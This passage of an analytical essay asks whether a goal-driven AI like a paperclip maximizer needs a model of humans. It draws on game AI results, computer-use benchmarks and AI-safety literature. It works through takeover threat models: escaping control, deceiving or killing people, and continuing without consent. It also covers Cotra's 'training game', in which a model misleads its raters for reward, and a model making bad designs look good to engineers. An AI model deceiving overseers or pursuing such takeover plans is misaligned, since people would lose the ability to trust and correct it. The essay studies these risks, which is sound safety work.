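With three or more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from doing badly, even in a zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced, and each may do badly despite having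 played an equilibrium strategy.

Their poker program, Pluribus, did well without the guarantee. It learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without using any human games, and did not adapt to its opponents' habits. It was tested against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one test, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won 32 per thousand, with a standard error of 15. So even with several opponents, a program may not need a model of people if the players have little to gain from helping one another, as in poker.

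In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for a majority of its 34 supply centres. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that no player can win without help from others. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the order the other player wrote. Allies therefore face the courier's problem every turn, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk to each other.

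In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA on this version entirely by self-play. They first trained it on a two-player variant, which is pure conflict, and it beat top human players with an average score of 78% over 26 games, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% that equal players would average. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

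DORA had become very good at a style of play that only DORA used. Even two versions from separate training runs played incompatibly. When one copy of either version played among six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on the version. The researchers also trained a program that started from human games and improved through self-play while continuing to consider humanlike moves. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. The SearchBots were programs that had learned from people, so tests against them are indirect evidence about people.

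Direct evidence came from Cicero, a Meta program that played the full game of Diplomacy, including private negotiation in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data may fail to produce a good partner for people "even with infinite compute and model capacity". A program will not learn from playing against itself which of several workable conventions people use.

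Cicero's designers had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included messages. They used the messages to train a language model to negotiate, and the moves to train a model that imitates human play. To predict player i, Cicero assumes that the player wants to do well but also tends to play as people usually do. It gives the player this modified utility:

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

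Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected result. The imitation model supplies τᵢ, its prediction from the board and the conversation so far. D measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that departure. Cicero predicts that the player will follow human custom when λ is large, and will break with custom whenever that improves the expected result when λ is near zero. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a penalty of this kind predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation in earlier tests, and produced much stronger play.

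Cicero then played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know during the games that they were playing a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Its social skill was narrower than these results suggest, because it weighed its messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves and did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship later in the game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the designers suspect that this time pressure helped its mistakes pass for human ones.

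Some later bargaining experiments use language models, but they measure different things. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes games in which 216 people traded chips in groups of three, after which AI agents played each other from the same starting positions. This compares how people and agents bargain, but an agent can do well without predicting people because it never plays against them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people bargain with each other in live games while an AI acted as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. A coach comments on an offer the person has drafted, so much of the understanding of the other players can come from that person. A delegate's success depends more directly on the AI's own ability to deal with people.

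### How far the games resemble the paperclip machine's situation

All these games have a rule book that lists every legal move. A paperclip machine in conflict with people who want to switch it off would have no such list. To be safe, it would need to know what people can do, such as cutting its power, blocking its roads or refusing it spare parts. It would not strictly need a model of people to predict what they will do. But guarding every cable and road would take a great deal of steel, and if the machine could predict that people would try the power station first, it could guard just that building. A model of people can therefore be very useful in the real world, even in pure conflict, because it saves the machine from preparing for thousands of things that people could do but won't.

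A program that plays a game such as Go also has to face its opponent, whereas a machine in the real world might avoid people altogether or, as Bostrom suggests, block or kill them. If people could no longer affect its factories, V(h) would be close to zero. To find a place where nobody will interfere, the machine would have to predict people to some extent, but it might only need to know that few of them visit the seabed.

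The courier example is the better guide when the machine needs people's cooperation, as in buying steel or hiring workers. Several of these experiments may exaggerate the disadvantage of starting without a model, because their agents were fixed and could not learn from their partners. A machine that went to entrance A and missed four deliveries in a row could try B, and from then on it would have a crude model of couriers. Learning this way only works if the machine can recover from early mistakes. If its first odd request led its owner to switch it off, it would have to understand the owner beforehand.

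The seven-player results also suggest that human conventions matter less to a machine as people become a minority of those it deals with. SearchBot had learned from human games, but that knowledge helped it little in a game with six DORAs. A paperclip machine that dealt mostly with copies of itself could likewise use conventions that no person knew. Copies from the same training run would have compatible conventions, but separately trained machines might not, just as the two versions of DORA did not. Anyone else who wanted to deal with the copies would need a model of the machine.

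## Which steps of a plan pass through people

A paperclip machine could manage without social skill if no step of its plan needed a person's labour or permission. Software can already do parts of such a plan alone, but people still dig the ore, repair the power lines and sign the permits. How much social skill the machine needs depends on which steps require people and on what those people want before they will help.

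### Interfaces for users and channels for action

Makers give a system an intuitive interface to help the people who use it. The function U counts paperclips and the seconds each one lasts, so ease of use does not directly add to it. A confusing control panel would lower U only if it drove away someone whose help the machine needed.

A program on a server can act on the world only by sending out text, clicks, payments or commands to other machines. Some of the channels for doing this are made for software. An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send another a request in a fixed format. But much of commerce and administration relies on web forms, PDF guides and portals designed for people to read on a screen. A system that could only use APIs would be unable to deal with a good deal of it.

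XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can use software of this kind. An agent gets a real desktop, copies of 31 web services and one of 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, operate an old reimbursement portal, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and find an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working.

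The benchmark grades the result against about 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports full completion, which means passing every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed, so an agent could have a partial score of 75% without completing any task.

When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent fully completed about a fifth of the tasks. In October, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, showed more than twice that. OpenAI reports only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, which took roughly 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev tracks such company-reported results alongside independent ones. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combined two openly available models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, in a system that practises with unfamiliar software before taking the test.

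| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0*, all 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, all 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI, highest listed run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev; Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, offline tasks only |
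| RSIAgent | 42.68% | 78.98% | Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 82 offline tasks |

These rows are not a reliable ranking. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading. Snorkel AI lists another run of Claude Opus 5 at the same setting, which fully completed 31.43% of the tasks and had a partial score of 68.31%. RSIAgent used the actual test task as a reference when choosing its practice, and without that practice it fully completed 37.80% of the tasks. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra. According to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points of partial credit on a different test of professional work.

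Clicking and typing are no longer the main obstacle. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists the top agent at 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, an older test whose tasks take a person a few minutes. The agents that XLANG Lab tested in June mostly failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived halfway through, skipped checks, or guessed when they should have asked the user. In the lab's comparison by task length, no model finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Newer agents are better, but Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that a November benchmark covering six kinds of platform still found them well behind people on long tasks, and a plan such as expanding a factory takes months.

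In six of the 108 tasks, the agent has to ask a simulated user a question because the answer isn't on the computer. A system can therefore get through every screen and still need a person to finish the task, and it has to notice when it does. Guessing instead of asking is a failure of social skill, though a modest one.

Agents don't always use screens designed for people. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface. Developers are also adding interfaces for software, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* scores agents that can choose between MCP tools and the graphical interface. As interfaces for software spread, a system will have less need for screens designed for people.

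People can also require human approval for a step that software could do alone. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash can operate a computer, but businesses can make it wait for a user's confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

### A paperclip plan in eight steps

Suppose the owners of a small paperclip company put a program in charge and tell it to expand output. The program can use the company's bank account, email and ordering systems. Its plan might have the following steps.

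| Step | Possible by software alone | Done today through people | Possible without people only with automated machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Renting servers, installing programs | Building and repairing data centres | Robotic construction and repair |
| Money | Selling online, paying bills | Buying the paperclips, approving accounts | No machinery helps while the customers are people |
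| Wire | Comparing prices, placing orders | Mining ore, making steel, drawing wire | Automated mines and mills |
| Machines | Designing them, ordering parts | Building and installing them | Robots that build machines |
| Transport | Booking lorries, tracking loads | Driving, loading, maintaining roads and ports | Driverless lorries, automated ports and road repair |
| Power | Choosing a supplier, timing production | Running power stations, repairing lines | Automated power stations and line repair |
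| Permits | Filling in the forms | Deciding whether to grant them | No machinery helps while officials decide |
| Continued operation | Watching for faults, scheduling repairs | Doing the repairs, deciding whether to let it run | Repair robots, but only for the repairs |

Software can arrange something at every step, but people still contribute labour or permission at each one. Automation could in principle replace all of the labour but not the permission, because a robot can't take the place of an official who refuses a permit. An AI system could get past the refusal only by changing the official's mind, finding another site, or becoming able to ignore the law.

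Getting permission for an ordinary expansion takes little social skill, since the owners asked for it and officials routinely approve factories. Someone with legal authority still has to sign. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person when it hires someone. The program in the example can act in the company's name, but it needs to stay on good terms with whoever controls the company.

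Software alone can now do some of the work of designing machines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) lists them as a voice-assistant hub, a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and says that all three worked without electrical modifications. Anthropic worked on the project with Diode, a company that makes circuit boards. A program that designed a better paperclip machine would likewise need a manufacturer.

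Running the factory is harder. Snorkel AI also has a test of manufacturing decisions, in which an agent must combine evidence from the plant floor, the engineers and the suppliers. The best model passes 27.8% of it on the first attempt. So at present the paperclip program would need experienced people for some of the decisions as well as for the physical work.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book deals with a far more ambitious plan, in which an AI takes control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one of its chapters, lists six abilities that would be particularly important: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined.

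Social manipulation is the only one of these capabilities that consists of dealing with people. A system could use it to escape human control, win support and get others to act as it wants. Economic productivity involves people as customers and suppliers, but mostly through prices. Strategizing includes overcoming opposition, so it requires a model of how people behave if the opponents are human. A general can predict an enemy for years without speaking to him, so strategizing needn't involve conversation.

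The other three are mainly technical. Hacking targets computers, though people own and defend them. Technology research could produce weapons, surveillance or spacecraft, and much of the work could be done on a computer until somebody has to build the result. In intelligence amplification, the system improves itself, which might include adding social skills it lacks.

Several of these abilities can serve the same purpose. Both hacking and social manipulation might free a system from human control. Hacking, productivity and, less directly, technology research could all bring it money. A system that was poor at persuasion might therefore achieve its goals in another way, which counts against the claim that every plan for taking over the world depends on social skill. However, a plan that avoids persuasion may still need people's labour. For example, a system that designs a spacecraft can't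 use the design unless it can get someone to build it.

Bostrom also argues that a fairly modest set of abilities, perhaps strong in only a few narrow areas, could eventually be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the reachable universe. A wise singleton is patient, careful about risks to its own existence, and without opponents. The argument assumes that the system has already dealt with everyone who might have stopped it, so it doesn't show that a system could reach that position without social skill.

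The summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a corresponding gain in power. He says that brains had already grown a great deal before humans appeared, without a corresponding gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison.

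### The people along the supply chain

In one version of Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and then kills people at the outset to remove opposition. Stinson objects that making paperclips on a planetary scale would require mining metals, moving them to factories, packing and storing the goods, running server farms, and maintaining the power grid, ports, roads and machinery. An AI that had killed everyone would have to do all this itself or have machines ready to do it. Stinson sees little in the progress of AI so far to suggest that people will disappear from cobalt mining or construction.

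Her more realistic example is a hive of intelligent bots, built to increase a technology company's share of the world's wealth. It could survive online for a while, but it would need software updates, and some of these might fail. To be autonomous, it would have to steal space on servers and keep adapting as the servers' owners changed their security. Other people could hack it. Programmers and network administrators could keep it going, but then it would depend on human help.

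Stinson concludes from this dependence that an intelligence that needs human labour has to secure people's cooperation, which requires understanding their goals and values.

Her example looks weakest where it relies on programmers. Mediasat reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers and windows. This is a company's account of its own product, and a prototype is far from software that people rely on. Still, a hive that could do as much might not need human programmers for its updates. It would still need people to maintain its servers, because code can't replace a failed power supply.

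### Labour from an impersonal market

The claim that a system that needs human labour must also understand people's values is harder to defend. Anyone who buys a tonne of wire pays for the work of miners, steelworkers and drivers without knowing what any of them care about. The mill's managers pay the staff, arrange their shifts and listen to their complaints, and the price of the wire includes the cost of that work. A program that ordered the wire would benefit from the managers' social skills without having them itself.

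This works best for standard goods with published prices. The program might have to negotiate if it needed an unusual machine, or if the wire came late and each side blamed the other. A company with money can hire a purchasing manager to do the negotiating, but the program would then need to find a good one and notice if she was cheating it.

The website RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, offers human labour to AI agents. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* explains that people post their skills and location, and agents find them through an API or MCP, assign them a task, and pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists dog-walking and describing a freshly fried egg roll among the jobs. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder Alexander Liteplo describes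 his business as turning humans into API endpoints, meaning that software could call on a person much as it calls on another program.

Many people seem willing to sign up, but there is much less evidence of people working. By July, the platform claimed more than 776,000 registrations, according to JURIST. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that when the platform had earlier claimed over 70,000, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work there and earned nothing. Liteplo claims that within two weeks the site reached 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000, which is four cents a user. This is the site's income, not the workers' pay, but it does not suggest a busy labour market.

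Landes also mentions an offer of $40 to collect a parcel from a post office. Thirty people applied, but the parcel was still uncollected. The offer alone attracted them, so the agent didn't need charm to find willing workers. Many things could have gone wrong after that, and whoever manages such a job has to choose among strangers, give clear instructions, and sort things out if the worker doesn't turn up or the clerk refuses to hand over the parcel. A market only partly removes the need for these ordinary social skills.

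Getting workers to trust the system is also difficult. JURIST points out that contract and labour law were not written for this arrangement. If the employer is not a legal person, an unpaid worker would have to pursue the website or whoever runs the agent. Workers may therefore want payment in advance or a human guarantor before they do anything expensive.

A market also stays impersonal only while the buyer is small. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagines an AI that excels only at trading stocks. If it gained a large part of the world's wealth, it could hire people for whatever it could not do itself. Another reader replies that the world would close its stock markets rather than let a single trader become so dominant. The reply may be too confident about how quickly governments would act, but a large buyer of wire would face the same problem. A company can buy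 ten tonnes without anyone asking why, but if it tried to buy all the wire in Europe, car makers, builders and their governments would ask.

### How far automation shrinks the dependence

Robots have welded car bodies for decades, so factories can do some steps without people. But a factory that needs no one on its production line may still depend on hundreds of people outside it who deliver parts, repair the robots and keep the electricity on. The number of workers in the building would therefore be a poor measure of how well a machine could manage without people.

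Recent progress is easier to see in software than in physical work. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but a good score does not mean that robots are doing repairs in mines. Stinson's doubts about cobalt and construction therefore remain reasonable for 2026, but they are less convincing as a limit on a superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at engineering, so it might automate jobs that human engineers have not.

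A superintelligence that started with only servers would need human labour, or machines that people had already built, to get its first robots and any other equipment of its own. Those robots could then build more, and its dependence on people could shrink quickly.

An AI system's dependence on people wouldn't shrink evenly as robots took over their work. Suppose robots handle everything in its supply chain except one kind of repair, which a dozen technicians do. The system now needs far fewer people, but production still stops if the technicians walk out. Each technician has more power over the system than any of the thousands of workers the robots replaced, so for a while it might have more reason to understand the people it still needs.

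The value of social skill to a plan depends on how many of the plan's steps rely on people. Suppose there are k such steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and the machine has only one try at each. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pᵏ. If better social skill raises p from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of success with eight such steps rises from 43% to 66%, a gain of 23 percentage points. The gain is 16 points with four steps, 5 with one, and zero with none.

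Social skill matters less when a machine can ask someone else after a refusal. If it can approach three wire suppliers, each of whom independently agrees with probability 0.90, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so it hardly matters whether the machine is pleasant to deal with. But it may have only one owner and one licensing authority, and if it offends them it has no one else to ask. Social skill matters most with people who have no substitute, and a larger labour market would not change that.

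### How large the goal is

A program with a company credit card could order a million paperclips, which take roughly a tonne of wire, from an existing manufacturer through a website. People would do nearly all the work, but the program would need no social skills to place the order and enter the delivery address correctly.

Doubling a paperclip factory's output involves staff, neighbours, inspectors and a bank, most of whom would accept the plan on certain conditions. The program has to learn these conditions and keep its promises over months or years. Developers have already let AI agents run small shops, which present some of the same problems. Ordinary social skill is useful at many steps of a plan this size, though human managers could supply much of it.

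The 10¹⁷ paperclips in Häggström's example would weigh 100 billion tonnes. The world makes a little under two billion tonnes of steel a year, so making them would take all of its output for more than fifty years. People need steel for houses, bridges and tractors, and no amount of tact would get them to give it all up for that long. Paying them would not work either, since there would soon be little left to buy. A machine with this goal could make some of the paperclips by concealing its plans or by persuading the people who control the mills, but that would require much more than ordinary social skill. To make them all, it would almost certainly need to be able to continue without people's consent. Until its own machines could mine the ore and do the repairs, it would have a reason to keep people alive and willing to work.

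## How a system with a narrow goal comes to have social skill

A goal of making paperclips does not provide social skill, so a machine that must keep its owner's trust has to get that skill another way. It may well have the skill before it has the goal, because developers usually build a general system first and find uses for it afterwards. The system that runs a paperclip company might already have learned about people from novels, emails and court records. It might also learn from the people who grade its answers, or develop the skill itself once a plan required it.

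### Learning from human text

A language model starts as a neural network with random settings. Developers run a huge collection of writing through it, and at each point the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training adjusts the settings to reduce

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the word that actually came next. L falls as the network gives that word a higher probability. Like the paperclip function U, L does not mention people.

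But people wrote the text, and much of it is about people. Suppose that in a story Marta hides a letter in her desk, her brother moves it to the attic while she is out, and the next sentence begins "Marta came home and went to fetch the letter from the …" To predict "desk" reliably in stories like this, a network has to represent in some form where Marta thinks the letter is, because if it only tracked the letter it would predict "attic".

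*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) gives a common explanation of why prediction leads to such general knowledge. A network can become fairly good at predicting many kinds of text by using crude statistics, and very good at predicting one narrow kind, such as newspaper wedding announcements, by memorizing it. To become very good at predicting many kinds, it has to learn deeper principles, including an intuitive grasp of psychology.

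Training on text mainly gives the network a model of humans. It still lacks much social skill, because a network that predicts quarrels well may continue a quarrel that its user wants to end. Developers turn some of this predictive ability into social skill by training the network further on examples of helpful behaviour. Neither stage of training has to give the system humanlike goals. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that humanlike competence does not imply a humanlike goal structure, so a company could use a system that learned from love letters to order wire.

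Stinson doubts that text is enough. She writes that language models interact with the world only through a narrow exchange of questions and answers, so they can repeat information but can't do much. Experts, she writes, think a system needs experience of the world to understand language, as a child learns the word "cup" by drinking from one. A character in the Chiang story she discusses makes the stronger claim that "experience is algorithmically incompressible."

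Text leaves out many social cues, since few people write down how long they paused before agreeing to a price, or who said nothing in a meeting. A system that learned only from text might therefore be poor at judging how people in a room are reacting. This matters less for a program that deals with suppliers by email, because its training included a lot of similar writing.

### Training on human approval

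Cotra's main argument concerns a later stage of training. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research from a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate a person using a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which people judge much of Alex's work and training makes the behaviour they reward more likely.

Much of what Alex learns this way is ordinary social skill, such as answering the question somebody meant to ask. Because the reward depends on what the raters think of the work, Alex can also get more reward by learning how they think. In Cotra's scenario, Alex would understand its raters at least as well as an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

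Suppose the raters misjudge a share q of the tasks, and on those tasks an answer that suits their mistake earns d more reward than an honest one. A system that can tell which tasks these are, and is honest on the rest, gains an average of

q × d

per task over a system that is always honest. If raters misjudge 2 tasks in 100 and the extra reward is 0.5, the gain is 0.01 per task. This is small, but training can pick up small advantages if they are consistent. It is also the value of a human model, V(h), during training, since a system that couldn't predict the raters wouldn't know when to mislead them.

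Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Better raters would reduce q, and penalties for deception would make it riskier. She argues that Alex would still play the game, only differently, unless these measures removed every case in which it could realize that deception would benefit it. Even then, honesty would do only as well as playing the game, because Alex could behave well throughout while watching for a chance to deceive.

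Her argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training works for very powerful models, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She does not claim that companies will race or be so careless. Some people have suggested that honesty may be such a simple strategy that training would lead to it even if it earned slightly less reward. She finds their arguments unpersuasive, but only experiments could settle which strategy training tends to produce.

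The skill that approval teaches may also be shallow. A model could learn to agree with whoever is asking without predicting anything about them. Many rewards, such as the game scores and automatic software checks that Cotra mentions, don't involve a person's judgement, and a system trained to exploit them would learn more about the checking program than about people. Pleasing a rater for ten minutes is also poor practice for maintaining a relationship over several years, such as one with a supplier.

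Developers also have some choice about what they reward. Drexler distinguishes two ways of scoring advice. If the score depends on the final outcome, the system benefits from getting the client to accept its advice, and manipulation can help. If the score depends on how well an option works given that the client has chosen it, the system has no such reason to influence the choice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

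### Self-improvement and indirect reach

A system that lacked social skill might be able to develop it. Bostrom distinguishes what an intelligence can do now, its direct reach, from what it could do after developing further abilities, its indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of another part of his 2014 book, illustrates this with different kinds of superintelligence, such as one made up of many smaller intellects and one that can do intellectual work people cannot. They are good at different tasks, but each could in time create the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

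*Superintelligence 8* applies the idea to social skill, suggesting that an AI that is strong at AI research might build its own. An AI skilled at improving intelligence, one of Bostrom's six superpowers, could then gain the other five indirectly. A paperclip machine that kept losing suppliers could collect records of successful negotiations, train a new component on them, and try it on the next supplier. It would need research ability, computing power and information about people, but it could start without social skill.

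Stinson rejects the idea that social and practical skills rise together with programming skill. In the usual story, a program writes a better programmer, which writes a better one still, and so on up to superintelligence. She points out that social and practical skills would also have to improve at every step, and finds it implausible that getting better at programming would improve them. She cites research on people, in which the traits that best predicted programming ability were openness, conscientiousness and introversion. Among school subjects, information technology had one of the lowest correlations with general intelligence.

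This is good evidence against assuming that a brilliant programmer must be brilliant with people, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's claim that a system could use one skill to build another. For example, the engineers behind today's chatbots did not need to be charming to build them. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, similarly accepts that a mind's abilities may be uneven, but denies that the argument depends on programming ability always going together with abilities such as social manipulation.

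The reply also suggests that programming ability may consist of separate abilities, such as searching for code that meets certain requirements and testing that code. For social skill, testing is likely to be the harder part. A machine can check in seconds whether code runs, but to find out whether an apology works, it needs an offended person or an adequate simulation of one. It can't build that simulation without already knowing a good deal about people.

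Practising social skills on real people takes time and may alarm them. Drexler separates the capacity to learn from competence, and indirect reach is only a capacity to learn. A machine whose owner is about to switch it off needs to be competent already, because it has no time to learn.

A system might also fail to notice that it lacks social skill. Stinson cites the sociologist Diana Forsythe, who found that AI engineers tended to consider technical problems the only interesting ones and social matters too trivial to count as problems. A system with the same bias could attribute every lost supplier to price and overlook social causes.

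### Leaving the human model out

If a human model makes manipulation easier, developers could try to build systems without one. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge AI safety researchers to put more effort into this. In their main example, engineers want an AI system to design the public transport for a new city. They first run it on data from invented cities in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments, and the engineers have to decide whether to use the system for the real city.

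Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the system had no model of humans. A system that models only transport can't tailor its designs to impress engineers, so if a design looks good to them, that is evidence that it is good. If the system also models engineers, it may have found a design that merely looks good to them.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

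(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose the system has learned to make bad designs convincing, so that the engineers approve 80% of those too. The chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The engineers did little better than chance. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit. They compare it to students who study past tests instead of the subject, so that high marks become a less and less reliable measure of what they know.

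Leaving out the human model does not make the audit fully independent. If the engineers keep rebuilding the system until they find no faults, they gradually select for faults they can't spot. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers redesign the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for their approval all the time.

They also want to make it harder for a system to start manipulating people. A system that predicts people accurately would need only a small change, perhaps just a bug, to start using its predictions against them. A system without a human model would first have to find out what mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Worse still, if a programmer got a sign wrong in a goal that referred to human preferences, the system might pursue whatever people least wanted. The same error in a puzzle-solving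 system would be much less dangerous.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a more specific design called STEM AI. Developers would train a system in a sandbox, only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modeling anything outside the sandbox. Such a system could be extremely valuable if it solved problems like protein folding. Hubinger did not think the restriction would be safe at every level of ability, because the best possible STEM AI would probably still have instrumental goals that conflicted with people's interests, and it might build other systems that did model the outside world.

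### What a system without a human model would lose

Tasks reveal information about the people who set them. A transport system, for example, needs seats wide enough for its passengers and trains at the hours when people go to work. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. One objection to STEM AI is that astronomy also reveals information about people, because a civilization might one day move the planets, and a system that predicted their orbits far enough ahead would have to predict what the civilization would do.

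Useful tasks are also hard to specify to a system that has no model of humans. If the engineers ask for the shortest average journey, the system might leave out the hospital because few people travel there. An assistant who understood the engineers would know they wanted the hospital included. If the system lacks that understanding, people have to think of every requirement themselves, and they usually miss some. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system that could prove theorems or build things atom by atom would not by itself make the future better, since people would still have to decide what to do with it.

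Systems without human models may also be less capable. Some jobs may require abilities that developers can most easily copy from people, and copying them could also give the system a lot of information about people. STEM AI also could not help make later systems safe for people, because that work requires thinking about people, yet its inventions might make those systems easier to build.

Drexler thinks developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. A translation program works better if it knows a lot about the world, including people, but that knowledge doesn't make it do anything other than translate. If he is right, keeping people out of the training data makes a system less capable in exchange for a safety benefit that a narrow task could provide. But Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits would remain, because a translator with a model of humans could learn to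 produce errors that its reviewers would not notice.

In a 2021 debate with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant gave a new main reason for avoiding human models. He thought overseers might learn to tell a system's thoughts about physics apart from its thoughts about people. But he had little hope that they could distinguish a system that modelled people to help them from one that did so to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thinking about people than to allow only the harmless kind.

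Under this policy, people can do less to supervise how the system reasons. A computer can test whether a bridge design would stand up. An engineer can also object to the reasoning behind the design, but her objections show the system what she notices and what convinces her. Garrabrant argued that a system could learn a model of people from such comments even if it only worked on physics. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before. He guessed that comments on reasoning might multiply what a physics system learned about people by ten, a figure he admitted making up, but would add only about 1% for a system that worked in sales.

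Without the comments, the system would have to find its own ways of reasoning by trial and error, and people might not be able to follow them. Developers would reduce the danger of manipulation but increase the danger from unguided reasoning. Garrabrant did not claim to know which danger was greater, and wanted researchers to keep working on both. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

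Shah's view also depended on how capable the system was. He thought training only on science would be less risky for a system somewhat smarter than people, since it would know too little about them to carry out a treacherous turn. He worried more about this approach with a far more capable system. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek resources and study the world to find them, and it could then learn about people very quickly. In Bostrom's terms, leaving people out of the training takes social skill out of the system's direct reach but leaves it within indirect reach, so the protection lasts only until the system has a reason and the means to learn it.

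### Theory of mind in language models

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that systems trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than systems trained on human text and video. But the leading general-purpose systems developed since then are language models, which are trained first on human text and then usually on human approval.

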